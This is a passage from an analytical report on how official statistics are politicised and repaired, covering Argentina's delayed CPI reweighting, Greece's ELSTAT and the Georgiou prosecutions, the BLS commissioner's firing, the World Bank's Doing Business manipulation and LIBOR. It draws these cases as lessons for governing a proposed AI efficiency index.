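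Two organisations have estimated how much the new method would have changed total inflation since December 2023. The Center of Argentine Political Economy (CEPA) calculated that it would have added 11%, according to the Buenos Aires Herald. In August 2026 the firm Qualy put inflation since that month at 344.3% with the new method, 15.5 percentage points above the official figure, as reported in El Ancasti's *La inflación acumulada habría sido 15,5 puntos mayor con el índice actualizado*. By Qualy's figures, prices rose to 4.443 times their starting level with the new method and 4.288 times with the old one, a difference of 3.6%, or a little over 1% a year. If CEPA also meant percentage points, the two estimates roughly agree. If it meant that prices would be 11% higher, its gap is about three times Qualy's.

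### The arguments over the delay

Caputo gave several reasons for the delay. He said he and President Javier Milei had always wanted to wait until inflation was under control, which in May 2025 he had expected to happen by January 2026. He blamed the delay on a "political attack" before the October 2025 elections. He also argued that if inflation fell after the change, people might attribute the drop to the new method and suspect manipulation. He expected the new weights to make very little difference.

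The worry about suspicion is reasonable in a country with Argentina's history. INDEC could have addressed it by publishing both indices side by side for a year or two, to show how much of any fall in inflation came from the change in method. If the change hardly matters, as claimed, that weakens the case for delay as much as the case against it. The main problem is that a government that waits for low enough inflation before introducing a new measure is choosing its method by the result, and is using the old method to judge whether inflation is low enough.

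Critics focused on who had made the decision. Raúl Llaneza, a union representative at INDEC, said the new index was ready to run and had been shelved for political reasons. He compared the episode to the takeover of January 2007. According to Reuters, the opposition congresswoman Julia Strada called the delay "a trick" to protect Milei's popularity. In its *LinkedIn post on Argentina CPI situation* (2026), the American Statistical Association accused the government of interference and pointed out that the method had been ready for over a year.

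Other events at INDEC gave the critics some support. Georgina Giglio, who directed its CPI, and Guillermo Manzano, who directed its living-conditions statistics, had both resigned in the previous year. The government's Tourism Secretariat had also stopped paying for INDEC's survey of travel in and out of the country, which showed Argentines spending heavily abroad. Defunding an unwelcome survey puts pressure on a statistics office even if nobody alters a figure. An unnamed official gave the Buenos Aires Herald a different account of the quarrel, saying that Lavagna had miscalculated the travel figures and was working for a former Peronist economy minister.

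The CPI also affects public finances and the exchange rate. Pensions rise with it and take up about 45% of the federal budget, according to the IMF. Federal spending before interest was 14.6% of GDP in 2025, so each extra 1% on pensions costs the government about 0.07% of GDP a year. The limits within which the peso may trade also widen in line with published inflation. Caputo did not mention either effect, and Strada's accusation was about popularity. The delay began as a way to protect the government's record, but it also saves the government a modest sum as long as the prices of services rise faster than those of goods.

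### Postponing a method and falsifying prices

The American Statistical Association opens its post by accusing Argentina of interfering with its statistics "once again". In both episodes a minister's office overrode statisticians on the CPI, but what INDEC then published was very different.

| | 2007 to 2015 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded prices | Published rates did not match prices in the shops | Llaneza, Strada and the American Statistical Association object to the delay, not to the prices |
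| Method | Changes that INDEC never disclosed | A known method, with weights from 2004 |
| Detailed series | INDEC stopped publishing several | INDEC still publishes the categories |
| Estimated understatement | About ten points a year | A little over 1% a year (Qualy) |
| Private estimates | Fines and threats of prosecution | Consultancies publish them every month |

Qualy and CEPA could estimate the effect of the delay because the price changes by category and the results of the spending survey are public, so anyone can recalculate the index. Nobody could do that for the false CPI of 2007, and economists had to collect their own prices. Postponing the new weights is much closer to choosing a convenient method than to inventing a number, and so far it has done far less damage than the false CPI did.

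The delay still matters, because the error grows while prices for services rise faster than prices for goods, and because the government has shown that it can overrule the head of INDEC on a technical question. The custodian of an AI efficiency index would similarly have to keep its tests of ability up to date. A minister who could postpone new tests until a better moment would have some control over the compute threshold without altering any data.

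### The position in late 2026

In May 2026 the IMF's staff suggested publishing inflation data with the updated weights early. They rated Argentina's data as adequate overall, but gave the coverage of its price statistics a C, the third of four grades, for shortcomings that somewhat hamper the IMF's work. In the memorandum accompanying the report, the Argentine government promised a new CPI "once disinflation is firmly established", with technical help from the IMF. The government gave no date for the new CPI, though it set deadlines for its promises about taxes and the budget in the same memorandum.

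The IMF had more leverage than in 2013 because Argentina now depended on its loans, but it did not use that leverage to get the new index. *Cómo seguirá el acuerdo con el FMI* (Arbia, 2026) reports that the IMF's board released about $1 billion in May and that Argentina passed the next review in October after meeting its targets for the budget and currency reserves. A milder response than in 2013 is defensible, since Argentina was supplying accurate prices with old weights, but the government has therefore faced no visible penalty for the delay.

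The wait could last years. Caputo never said what inflation rate would count as consolidated. *El Gobierno admite que la inflación bajará más lento* (Fernández Nadale, 2026) reports that in September the government moved its goal of single-digit annual inflation to 2029. If he meant single digits, INDEC will still be using 2004 spending patterns at the 2027 presidential election, and the newer survey will be more than ten years old when it enters the index.

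On 24 November the cabinet chief, Diego Santilli, told the Senate that the current CPI was robust and met international standards. He said that the method changes for technical reasons, such as new data, and again gave no date, according to Diario Jornada's *Santilli defendió la metodología del INdEC para medir la inflación* (2026). That is hard to reconcile with Caputo's explanation in February, when the new data and method were ready but the minister objected to the timing. José Mayans, the leader of the Peronist senators, had also asked to see INDEC's internal documents, but Santilli replied that its technical reports and memoranda are not public. Outsiders therefore cannot check what INDEC's statisticians advised.

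## What restored trust in Greece's figures, and what did it cost the chief statistician?

Greece's deficit figures regained official acceptance on 15 November 2010, when Eurostat published them without a reservation. Greece by then had a new government and a new head of statistics, as Argentina would five years later. It had also made its statistics office independent by law, which Argentina never did. The office's president, Andreas Georgiou, then spent most of the next fifteen years defending himself in court.

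### The law, the inspections and the written promise

Law 3832 of 2010 replaced the National Statistical Service with the Hellenic Statistical Authority (ELSTAT), which answers to parliament instead of the finance minister. According to Andersen, the IMF had recommended legal independence for years. ELSTAT began with a president and a seven-member board. The law said that "ELSTAT" would compile and publish official statistics, and Greek judges later had to decide whether the president could do so without the board.

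In the same year, EU governments gave Eurostat a power they had refused it in 2005, to inspect the accounts of the ministries, municipalities and social security funds behind a country's totals during a "methodological visit". In a letter to the Greek parliament, Eurostat's director-general described how it had used the power (Radermacher, 2012). Eurostat visited Greece four times in 2010, including one long methodological visit, and three times in 2011. By March 2012 it had not made a methodological visit to any other country. It also gave Greece technical help, with experts from other EU countries.

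Some useful checks required no new powers. A witness told a Greek parliamentary committee that visitors from Eurostat had once presented two letters about hospital debts from the same finance minister, one replying to a parliamentary question and the other addressed to Eurostat. The amount in the reply was more than twice the amount in the letter to Eurostat. Radermacher pointed out that the reply was a public document, available on parliament's website.

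In early 2012 parliament endorsed a "Commitment on Confidence" in statistics, signed by the prime minister and the European Commission, in which the government promised not to interfere. That March, parliament set up an inquiry into how ELSTAT had calculated the 2009 deficit.

### Eurostat accepts the figures

The November 2010 release put Greece's 2009 deficit at 15.4% of GDP and its debt at 126.8%. A month earlier, the government's draft budget had used 13.8% and 115.4%. Hardouvelis and Monokroussos (2010), two economists at a Greek bank, noted in *Fiscal data revisions* that the changes were broadly in line with what markets expected, because the press had already reported their likely size.

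By March 2012 Eurostat had published Greek data without reservations three times in a row, and Andersen reports that it did so from 2011 to 2015. In August 2017 a European Central Bank spokesperson expressed full confidence in everything ELSTAT had released since 2010, according to Proto Thema (2017). The economist Miranda Xafa, a supporter of Georgiou and a former member of the IMF's staff and board, wrote in *The Kafkaesque adventure of former ELSTAT president Andreas Georgiou* (2025) that ELSTAT's method was still in use in October 2025.

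Outsiders were less sure about ELSTAT itself. Radermacher warned in 2012 that it was under many pressures and would struggle to consolidate its progress. Andersen writes that the IMF later questioned Greece's commitment to independent statistics and saw a risk that politicians would regain control of them.

### Fines for Spain and Austria

Since late 2011 the EU has been able to fine euro countries that misreport their deficit or debt, whether on purpose or through serious negligence. The Commission investigates, and the Council of member governments decides on a fine of up to 0.2% of GDP. The power does not cover misreporting from before it existed, so the EU could not fine Greece for its old figures.

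The Council first imposed such a fine in July 2015, on Spain. The region of Valencia had for years left health spending out of the accounts it sent to the national authorities, although its own audit office had warned about the practice. The calculation starts from 5% of the amount misreported:

**0.05 × €1,893 million = €94.65 million**

The Council then reduced the fine to €18.93 million, partly because only one regional body was at fault. Spain challenged the decision and lost at the EU's Court of Justice in September 2017.

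In May 2018 the Council fined Austria €26.82 million because the state of Salzburg had misreported its debt. As in Valencia, the finding was serious negligence, not intent. Austria's national statistics office had known of a possible problem since December 2012 but did not tell Eurostat until October 2013.

Spain's fine was 1% of the spending that Valencia had left out, too little to deter a government with billions at stake. Taxpayers pay such a fine, not the officials responsible. The published investigation, which identifies the offices at fault, may be the stronger deterrent. Neither case shows whether the Council would fine a government whose own finance ministry had falsified the figures.

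### The case against Georgiou

Georgiou, an economist who had made his career at the IMF, took over ELSTAT on 2 August 2010. His critics accused him of inflating the 2009 deficit to justify the austerity that Greece's lenders demanded. In January 2013 prosecutors opened cases against him and two other managers after accusations by Zoe Georganta, a former ELSTAT official, as reported in Agence Europe's *Commission attests to accuracy of Greek deficit figures* (2013).

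Several facts supported the accusers. The IMF was one of the lenders, and Georgiou still held a post there when he became ELSTAT's president. Within four months of his arrival, the estimated deficit rose from 13.6% of GDP to 15.4%. The revised accounts included the debts of state-owned companies, and the parliamentary inquiry asked why Eurostat had questioned the status of these companies only in 2009 if the rules had been the same since 2000. A larger deficit also gave the lenders grounds to demand deeper cuts, so an error of even one percentage point would have harmed many people.

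Georgiou's accusers also objected to how he had released the figures. Parliament had appointed a board that included senior statisticians, and he sent the revised data to Eurostat on 10 November 2010 without showing it to the board. Prosecutors also said he had failed to convene the board from that month until September 2011. An appeal court later found that he had meant to become a "quasi-one-person executive organ" and had usurped the board's powers. Whatever his motives, it is reasonable to want more than one person to see such an important number before it is released.

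Politicians from rival parties adopted the accusation. According to Xafa, people around the centre-right New Democracy believed the revision had pushed Greece deeper into austerity. In December 2014 Alexis Tsipras, leader of the left-wing Syriza, asked in a campaign speech why ELSTAT had "really" inflated the deficit. Xafa argues that both parties found it convenient to blame the bailout on a statistician instead of on the governments that had run up the debt.

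### The replies

Greece agreed its first bailout in May 2010, three months before Georgiou started work, when the official estimate was already 13.6%. His revision therefore cannot have caused the bailout, which rebuts part of the accusation. It could still have affected what the lenders asked for later. The revision was 1.8 points, larger than the further rise of 0.3 to 0.5 points that Eurostat had warned of in April.

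Radermacher replied that Eurostat had raised the issue of the state-owned companies during a visit in 2002, and that the same rules applied to every EU country. Those rules count some state-owned companies as part of government, depending on what they do and how they earn their money. Other countries had reclassified companies too, some of them many years earlier.

The Commission confirmed the 2009 figures in January 2013, the day after the cases opened. In July 2017 its spokesperson said it had already made clear its view of ELSTAT's accuracy, according to Proto Thema's *Prosecutor says Greece's former statistics boss is guilty* (2017). Accusers could discount these statements because the Commission had helped to design and supervise the bailout, and Eurostat is part of the Commission. The Tsipras government's position is harder to dismiss because the government had strong political reasons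 to reject the figures. By August 2017 it too said it did not question the data behind its loan programme, according to Proto Thema.

The dispute over the board depended on which rule applied. The appeal court relied on the Greek law that gave the task of publishing to ELSTAT as a body, while Georgiou cited the European Statistics Code of Practice, under which the head of a national office has "sole responsibility" for methods and for the content and timing of releases. Radermacher agreed with Georgiou and added that the EU sets the method for calculating deficits, so a national board would not be expected to discuss or decide the details.

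Georgiou's argument is strongest against letting the board vote on the figures. If the rules say that a hospital's unpaid bill counts as spending, a majority vote cannot change that. But he could have shown the board his figures without letting it veto them, and the code does not forbid that. He was charged both with not telling the board and with not obtaining its consent. In 2015 the EU wrote the head's sole responsibility into a binding regulation, which settled the matter for later presidents but did not resolve his case.

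### The rulings

Georgiou faced criminal charges over the deficit, three separate charges of breach of duty, and a civil suit for slander.

| Accusation | Rulings in his favour | Rulings against him |
|---|---|---|
| Inflating the 2009 deficit | Judges cleared him three times, the last in 2019 | Supreme Court annulled the first two decisions |
| Keeping a post at the IMF | Acquitted in December 2016 and August 2017 | None |
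| Not convening the board | Acquitted in December 2016 and August 2017 | None |
| Releasing the figures without the board's consent | Acquitted in December 2016; conviction annulled in 2026 | Convicted in August 2017; Supreme Court upheld the conviction in June 2018 |
| Slander (civil) | Supreme Court annulled the appeal decision in May 2023 | Lower court in 2017; appeal court in 2021 |

No court convicted him of falsifying the deficit, but clearing him took three attempts because judges kept reopening the case. In May 2018 the Supreme Court annulled his acquittal of May 2017, the second time an acquittal of his had been annulled, according to the American Statistical Association's *ASA Board Decries Second Annulment of Former Greece Chief Statistician’s Acquittal* (2021). That September an appeals prosecutor recommended that he stand trial for false certification, a felony, according to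 in.gr's *Third trial possible for former Hellenic Statistical Authority chief Georgiou* (2018). Judges rejected the charge in 2019.

The conviction for bypassing the board had a similar history. Three judges had unanimously acquitted Georgiou, according to the American Statistical Association's *Tentative Justice Won for Greece’s Georgiou* (2021), but the prosecutor appealed. The appeal court gave him a suspended two-year prison sentence.

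The slander suit concerned a 2014 press release. Georgiou could have lost even if everything he had written was correct, because Greek law recognises "simple slander", which means making true statements that damage somebody's reputation (Amstat News, the American Statistical Association's magazine, 2023). The plaintiff eventually dropped the suit, according to a May 2024 opinion article, *The judicial ordeal of ELSTAT's Andreas Georgiou continues*.

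### The Strasbourg judgment and the retrial

Before the Supreme Court ruled on the board case in 2018, Georgiou asked it to consult the EU's Court of Justice on what "sole responsibility" meant. A national court of last resort may decline such a request, for instance because the answer is obvious, but it must give a reason. The Supreme Court rejected his appeal without mentioning the request.

In March 2023 the European Court of Human Rights ruled unanimously that this silence had denied him a fair trial. The Greek government had argued that the code was clear enough and that an answer from the EU court would not have changed the outcome. The judges replied that nobody could tell from the ruling whether the Supreme Court had considered the request or ignored it (European Court of Human Rights' *Georgiou v. Greece* (2023)).

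The Strasbourg court's judgment was narrower than some of Georgiou's supporters have claimed. He wanted Greece to reopen the case, and the judges agreed that this would be the right remedy. They awarded him no money because he had asked for none, and they did not decide whether the board should have voted. The 2024 opinion article is wrong to state that the court acquitted him and fined Greece.

Greece challenged the ruling in June 2023 and withdrew the challenge in July, according to Amstat News. The International Statistical Institute's *ISI Statement on the Reopening of the Case Against Andreas Georgiou* (2025) records that Georgiou then applied for a retrial and the Supreme Court granted it. At the hearing on 19 September 2025, a deputy prosecutor of the Supreme Court said the judges who convicted Georgiou had misinterpreted the code. The prosecutor proposed that the court annul the conviction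 and end the prosecution, according to Xafa.

The Supreme Court did annul it, as Il Sole 24 Ore's *Grecia, l’uomo della verità sui conti assolto dopo 15 anni di persecuzioni* (2026) reported on 14 September 2026. The investigation began in September 2011, so the proceedings lasted three times as long as his term at ELSTAT.

### What the prosecutions exposed

ELSTAT's independence protected its figures better than it protected its president. The law had removed the office from the finance ministry, and the government had promised in writing not to interfere, but prosecutors and a private plaintiff still pursued Georgiou over how he had done his job. Successive governments then refused to defend him in public. Xafa writes that the EU and the IMF repeatedly asked them to, and that they replied that they could not comment on pending cases. That principle is respectable, but a minister could have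 said the figures were right without commenting on the charges.

The prosecutions also gave later statisticians at ELSTAT a reason to hesitate before raising the deficit, even when they find a missing bill. In Amstat News in November 2026, the statistician James Cochran argued that institutions should protect integrity so that it doesn't require heroism. The head of an office that compiles an AI efficiency index could face similar pressure after raising the index, since companies that came under the law as a result would have the motive and the money to sue. A law that only protects the office from ministers would leave its head exposed to those lawsuits.

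### Which repair did the work?

Two of the reforms came too late to explain why the figures of November 2010 were acceptable. The power to impose fines followed about a year later, and parliament endorsed the Commitment on Confidence in 2012. Both may have helped to prevent falsification afterwards.

Greece's earlier attempt at repair, in 2004, offers a rough comparison. Then, too, a new government opened the books and Eurostat corrected years of false figures. Radermacher says Eurostat saw an improvement at the time because Greece had fixed the specific problems Eurostat had identified. But the statistical service remained under the finance ministry, Eurostat still could not inspect source accounts, and Greece could borrow freely. Within a few years, officials were again reporting false figures, so a change of government and a thorough correction were evidently not enough to prevent a repeat.

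All three of those conditions had changed by late 2010, so we can't tell from the comparison which change mattered most. Access to source accounts has the clearest link to the fault, because even an independent ELSTAT could have kept receiving false data from the General Accounting Office. Independence addresses a different fault, in which a minister orders statisticians to use a number they don't believe.

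The bailout is probably why these powers had any effect. Xafa writes that Greece's European creditors demanded accurate statistics when the crisis broke out. Greece depended on each instalment of their loans, so a ministry that turned away Eurostat's inspectors would have put the next payment at risk. Without that pressure, the inspectors might have received the same polite and unverifiable answers as before.

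The last bailout ended in 2018, and the EU kept Greece under closer supervision until 2022. If Xafa is right that ELSTAT still uses the same method, the repair has lasted even though the lenders have lost most of their leverage. The pressure that ended Georgiou's prosecution came from the Strasbourg court rather than the lenders.

Argentina's experience shows that official statistics can be honest without the legal independence that Greek law provides. Its CPI became credible in 2016 although the government could still dismiss the head of INDEC at will. Legal independence may matter more when a later government dislikes the result. In 2026 an Argentine minister stopped a new index that INDEC had scheduled. A Greek minister would have to get around both national and EU law to do the same to ELSTAT.

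### Does honesty lower the cost of borrowing?

Governments would have a reason to keep their statistics accurate without an outside enforcer if accuracy made borrowing cheaper, and some cross-country evidence suggests it does. Since 1996 the IMF has run the Special Data Dissemination Standard, whose members promise to publish certain statistics on a timetable and describe their methods. In *Sovereign Borrowing Cost and the IMF's Data Standards Initiatives* (2006), John Cady and Anthony Pellechio estimated that joining reduced the spread on emerging countries' new bonds (the extra interest they pay compared with a very safe borrower) by about a fifth.

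Rachel Glennerster and Yongseok Shin, in *Does Transparency Pay?* (2008), studied 23 emerging economies that joined the standard or allowed the IMF to publish its reports on them. Their spreads, the extra interest they paid above the safe rate, fell by an average of 11%, and by more in countries that had been less open. For a country with a spread of four percentage points, that saves 0.44 points, or €4.4 million a year on each €1 billion borrowed.

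Governments choose when to become more open, and may do so just as they bring their finances under control, which would lower spreads anyway. Glennerster and Shin reduce this problem by looking closely at the timing of each change, but cannot remove it. Their results also come from countries in more ordinary circumstances than Greece in 2010. The yield on Greek ten-year bonds rose from under 5% in October 2009 to more than 11% in November 2010, as revisions brought the official deficit figure closer to the truth. The correction was not the only cause, but a government that has hidden bad news for years cannot expect to borrow more cheaply when the news comes out.

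Belonging to the IMF's standard is also a poor guarantee that a country's figures are true. The standard governs which statistics a country publishes and when, and Argentina and Greece both belonged to it while they were misreporting.

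## Would an established agency, an international body or an industry panel be safer?

In both Argentina and Greece, the government had a stake in a statistic and power over the office that compiled it. An AI efficiency index could go instead to an agency with a long record of independence, an international organisation, or a panel of companies that know the field. All three have run into trouble. The US president fired the head of the Bureau of Labor Statistics over an unwelcome jobs report, the World Bank altered its own ranking of countries, and banks misreported the rates behind LIBOR, the interest-rate benchmark.

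### An established agency: the Bureau of Labor Statistics

The Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) compiles the official US figures for jobs and inflation. On 1 August 2025 it reported that the economy had added only 73,000 jobs in July, and it cut its earlier estimates for May and June by a combined 258,000, according to ANI's *Trump fires Bureau of Labor Statistics Commissioner, citing rigged jobs' numbers*. Hours later President Trump fired the commissioner, Erika McEntarfer.

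Revisions of this kind are routine. Every month the bureau asks almost 120,000 businesses and government bodies how many people are on their payrolls (Baker, 2026, *Jobs Revisions Show Small Loss, Manufacturing Among Big Losers*). About 68% of firms respond each month, according to Bill Beach, a former commissioner (cited in Talking Points Memo, *In Firing the BLS Chief, Trump Escalates His Administration's War on Data*). The bureau publishes an estimate from the answers it has and recalculates when the late ones come in. Beach thought late answers probably explained the cuts to the May and June estimates.

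Late answers change the estimate when the firms that send them differ from the rest. Suppose firms with 68% of all workers answer on time and have increased their staff by 1%, while the others answer late and have cut theirs by 1%. The first estimate of job growth is 1%. The revised one is:

**(0.68 × 1%) − (0.32 × 1%) = 0.36%**

Nearly two thirds of the reported growth has disappeared, even though nobody made a mistake. The United States has roughly 160 million payroll jobs, so a revision of 258,000 changes the total by less than 0.2%. The revision looks large only because monthly growth is a small difference between two large numbers.

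Once a year the bureau also checks the survey against employers' unemployment insurance filings, which cover nearly the whole workforce. The survey misses job losses at firms that have closed, since they no longer answer, and job gains at firms too new to be in the sample. Baker reports that after this check the bureau cut its estimate by 598,000 jobs for the year to March 2024 and by 898,000 for the following year. The preliminary cut for the year to March 2026 is 79,000.

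### What Trump alleged, and what the procedures allowed

Trump called the July figures "rigged" to make him and the Republicans look bad. He also said the bureau had faked job numbers before the 2024 election to help his opponent, Kamala Harris, according to The Washington Times (2025). He offered no evidence of manipulation (Camino Gonzalez, 2025, *Trump fires labor data chief over disappointing jobs report*), and PolitiFact's fact-checkers rejected the claim about the election. A year later there was still no evidence that anyone had manipulated the data, according to Mutikani (2026, *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner*).

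McEntarfer would also have found the figures hard to falsify. The American Statistical Association's *The Nation's Data at Risk* (2025) reports that the commissioner takes no part in producing the job estimates and sees them only shortly before their release. The Economic Policy Institute's *Firing BLS Commissioner Erika McEntarfer* explains that the bureau belongs to the Department of Labor but works without direction from it, and that most of its staff are career civil servants. To falsify the figures, a commissioner would have needed help from people whose jobs did not depend on her politics. A large falsehood would also have shown up later, when the bureau compared its survey with the insurance filings.

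These procedures did not protect McEntarfer herself. The Senate had confirmed her in January 2024 to a four-year term, but the president removed her in its second year over figures that she had not produced.

### The post and the data since August 2025

Trump first chose E.J. Antoni, a conservative economist and critic of the bureau, to replace McEntarfer, but withdrew the nomination when some Republicans objected. A longtime deputy, William Wiatrowski, ran the bureau in the meantime. On 7 August 2026 the Senate confirmed Brett Matsumoto in a single 51–47 vote on dozens of nominees. Matsumoto is an inflation specialist who joined the bureau in 2015 and was on leave at the White House Council of Economic Advisers when Trump picked him. He told senators that career staff would have to approve any change to data or methods, and that the bureau would announce each change in advance with the research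 behind it.

The bureau has kept publishing bad news. It reported job losses in several months of 2025 and 2026, and on the morning of Matsumoto's confirmation it announced the largest downward revisions since those over which McEntarfer lost her job. On 4 December 2026 it cut its estimate of September's job growth from 60,000 to 3,000 and October's from 165,000 to 144,000, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Payroll Data Put Combined September-October Gain at 147,000* (2026). Frightened staff could still make a bad figure look less bad before publishing it, but a bureau that wanted to please the president would have had strong reason to avoid revisions like these.

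Missing data have done more harm than any known distortion. During a 43-day government shutdown in 2025, the bureau could not survey households, so it published no unemployment rate for October, the first month it had ever missed. Staff can collect payroll forms late, but they can't go back and record what shops charged in October, so the bureau could not publish monthly inflation rates for October or November either.

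The bureau had also reduced its sample of consumer prices and ended about 350 producer price indices for lack of resources. Mutikani reports an estimate that more than a third of its senior posts were vacant at the start of 2026. Most of this resulted from years of underfunding by administrations of both parties and from the mass layoffs and resignations of 2025, when many experienced staff left, rather than from the firing. An honest agency can still miss a release if it lacks money or staff.

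A change in employment rules may matter more than who is commissioner. The administration plans to reclassify about 50,000 federal employees who work on policy, which would make them easier to fire. Erica Groshen, who led the bureau from 2013 to 2017, welcomed Matsumoto's appointment but fears that the new category will include employees of statistical agencies. That would weaken job protections for the career staff who kept the commissioner from controlling the numbers.

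### An international body: the World Bank's *Doing Business* ranking

No single government can dismiss the head of an international organisation, but the organisation depends on its member governments for money and may have to publish numbers about them. The World Bank's annual *Doing Business* report ranked countries, 190 of them in 2019, by how easy their rules made it to run a company. About 60 staff and consultants sent questionnaires to local experts and turned some 490,000 data points into scores on 41 indicators, according to the World Bank's internal audit, *Data Integrity in the Production Process of the Doing Business Report* (2020).

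The Bank later hired the law firm WilmerHale to find out how false figures had entered the 2018 and 2020 editions. The firm's lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. Machen, Jones and colleagues (2021) set out their findings almost day by day in *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020*.

In 2017 the Bank was negotiating with its members for more capital, and China's contribution mattered. Chinese officials repeatedly complained that their country's rank of 78 did not reflect its reforms. The investigators did not accuse them of impropriety, since many governments lobbied the Bank about their rankings. In October the draft of the 2018 edition ranked China 85th. China's score had improved, but the scores of similarly placed countries had improved more. A manager approved the report for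 printing on 16 October, and over the next few days the Bank's leaders and their staff looked for a way to change China's rank.

| Option | China's rank | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the figures as calculated | 85 | Approved, then held back |
| Add Hong Kong's data to China's | 70 | Rejected for political reasons |
| Count only the better of Beijing and Shanghai | Better than 85 | Dropped, because it also raised other countries |
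| Change three of China's data points | 78 | Published on 31 October |

The team chose the three data points because they were open to "reasonable question" and changing them would do the least damage to the rest of the report. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, for which the team had first withheld full marks. A more generous reading was defensible because experts disagreed about the law's effect, and no other country's score changed because no other country had the same law. The other two concerned starting a business and paying taxes. Together the changes raised China's score by nearly one point and moved it up seven places, to the same rank as the year before.

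The Hong Kong and two-city options would have changed the method, and outsiders might have noticed. The secured-loans change required only a different answer to a legal question on which honest experts disagreed. An outsider who saw the final score could not have told that somebody had picked that answer to fit the rank.

### Who applied the pressure, and how they answered

Machen and colleagues traced the pressure over China to the offices of the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, and its chief executive, Kristalina Georgieva. Kim's aides held up printing and asked for the Hong Kong calculation. Georgieva then took charge of the problem and, with her adviser Simeon Djankov, pressed for specific changes to China's data. Djankov, a founder of the report, wrote "Excellent work" in the e-mail approving the final version.

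The investigators found no proof that Kim had ordered a false figure. Kim suggested that his staff might have mistaken his wish to be informed for an instruction, but also thought it unlikely that they had acted on their own. Djankov said he did not remember the e-mail and denied any part in revising the report. The investigators did not believe him, because other e-mails and the Bank's door records contradicted his account.

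Georgieva had become head of the IMF by the time the findings came out. She said she disagreed "fundamentally" with the findings and interpretations about her role (IMF, 2021). The IMF's board met eight times on the matter and heard both her and the lawyers (MercoPress, 2021). It expressed full confidence in her and said its review "did not conclusively demonstrate" that she had played an improper role, according to *IMF backs Kristalina Georgieva after report she had ranking data manipulated* (Kurtenbach, 2021). A lack of conclusive evidence does not show that the investigators were wrong. The same board had censured Argentina over its statistics eight years earlier.

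The false figures in the 2020 edition had other causes. Djankov, by then a director in the Bank's research department, did not want Jordan to rank as the most improved country. He sent an employee to check Jordan's reforms, and when they proved genuine, the team raised Saudi Arabia's score to move it ahead of Jordan. Saudi Arabia was paying the Bank for advice, some of it on how to do better in the ranking. Djankov said two of the Bank's Middle East officials had prompted the change, which they denied.

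Djankov also had the team disregard three of Azerbaijan's reforms that it had already checked, because he suspected the government of influencing the local experts. This lowered Azerbaijan's score by nearly two points. He then brought forward a change in method that reduced it further. He maintained that leaving out the reforms was right, and the investigators conceded that some of his decisions could plausibly be justified. The Bank had no written rule against changing the method at the last minute, so his staff had no rule to cite when they objected.

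### Why the Bank's own checks failed

Three people were supposed to review every figure. Staff eventually reported nine irregular changes, and the auditors found that five of them had passed all three reviews. The reviewers belonged to the team under pressure, so a third reviewer added little protection. Of the 15 team members the auditors interviewed, nine said they had come under pressure to manipulate data and eight said they had manipulated it.

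Most of the irregular changes were made late in the process. Before publication the team circulated the draft throughout the Bank for comment, so officials who dealt with the ranked governments saw the results while there was still time to alter them. In three editions the team made 112 changes after this stage, and the department's managers left no record of approving any of them. Eleven users could unlock a country's finished data without the software recording it.

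The team told management about the irregularities in June 2020, almost three years after the China decision and only after Djankov had left. Employees feared for their jobs, and some consultants on short contracts feared losing the right to live in the United States. Djankov had also told a team meeting that he had contacts in the ethics office and would learn of any complaint. Paul Romer, who was responsible for the 2017 edition, recalls in *Recent Timeline for the Doing Business Scandal* that he had already been worried about how easily somebody could manipulate the rankings.

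The Bank paused the report in August 2020, according to its *Doing Business Data Irregularities Statement* (2020). That December, the Bank's corrections put China back at 85th, removed Saudi Arabia from first place among the improvers and moved Azerbaijan into the top ten, according to Bloomberg's *World Bank Corrects Country Rankings After Probe of Altered Data*. In September 2021 the Bank's board released the lawyers' findings and the Bank closed *Doing Business* for good, as Fox Business' *World Bank cancels flagship 'doing business' report after investigation* reported.

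### The successor, B-READY

The Bank replaced *Doing Business* with Business Ready, or B-READY, which scores countries on ten topics but drops the overall rank that China and the Bank had quarrelled over. An article on johansen.se (2025) reports the criticism that B-READY is only a more fragmented ranking that is harder to interpret. An overall rank could also return, since the World Bank's *General Methodology* allows for aggregate scores.

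B-READY still relies on local experts to describe the law, but it also surveys a large sample of businesses about what happens in practice. Their answers are harder for a manager to reinterpret than a single statute. A published manual now sets out how to produce the data and reports, which should give staff the written rules they lacked under Djankov.

In 2023 the Bank promised to publish all the raw data, scores and calculations, according to Engineering News' *World Bank project to produce open-access investment climate reports for 180 countries*. It has largely kept the promise. In *B-READY 2025*, San Martin and Huryol (2025) ran the report's code on a new computer in about 35 minutes and reproduced every result. All the code is public, but some of the data are available only with permission. For those files they published digital fingerprints, short codes that change if anybody edits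 the file, so researchers who later obtain the data can check that they are the same.

San Martin and Huryol did this check for the Bank, though outsiders can repeat much of it. A rerun can detect a wrong formula or a score that does not follow from the data, but not an answer that somebody changed before the files were final. Rerunning the 2018 edition would have given China a rank of 78 every time, because its three altered data points were already in the files.

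### An industry panel: LIBOR

LIBOR, the London Interbank Offered Rate, was meant to show what large banks paid to borrow from one another. Lenders used it to set the interest on mortgages, company loans and financial derivatives, and by 2012 contracts with a face value of around $300 trillion depended on it. The British Bankers' Association, a trade body, ran it. Every working day each bank on a panel estimated the rate at which it could borrow just before 11 a.m., whether or not it had borrowed anything. The association's agent dropped the highest quarter and the lowest quarter of the estimates and averaged the rest (a trimmed mean).

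Trimming stops a wild estimate from entering the average, but a false estimate can still move the result. Take a panel of eight banks, where the two highest and two lowest submissions drop out:

| Case | Two lowest (dropped) | Middle four (averaged) | Two highest (dropped) | Published rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All honest | 2.00, 2.02 | 2.04, 2.06, 2.08, 2.10 | 2.12, 2.14 | 2.07% |
| One bank lies | 1.90, 2.00 | 2.02, 2.04, 2.06, 2.08 | 2.12, 2.14 | 2.05% |
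| Three banks lie | 1.90, 1.90 | 1.90, 2.00, 2.02, 2.04 | 2.12, 2.14 | 1.99% |

If the bank that should have submitted 2.10% lies and submits 1.90%, the calculation discards the false figure. But that figure takes up one of the two lowest places, which pushes another bank's honest submission of 2.02% into the average. The published rate falls by 0.02 percentage points, which is worth $500,000 on a three-month derivative contract with a face value of $10 billion. A submission of 0.50% would have had the same effect, so trimming limits the damage a single bank can do. It no longer gives this protection once three of the eight banks collude, because two false figures fill the discarded places and the third enters the average.

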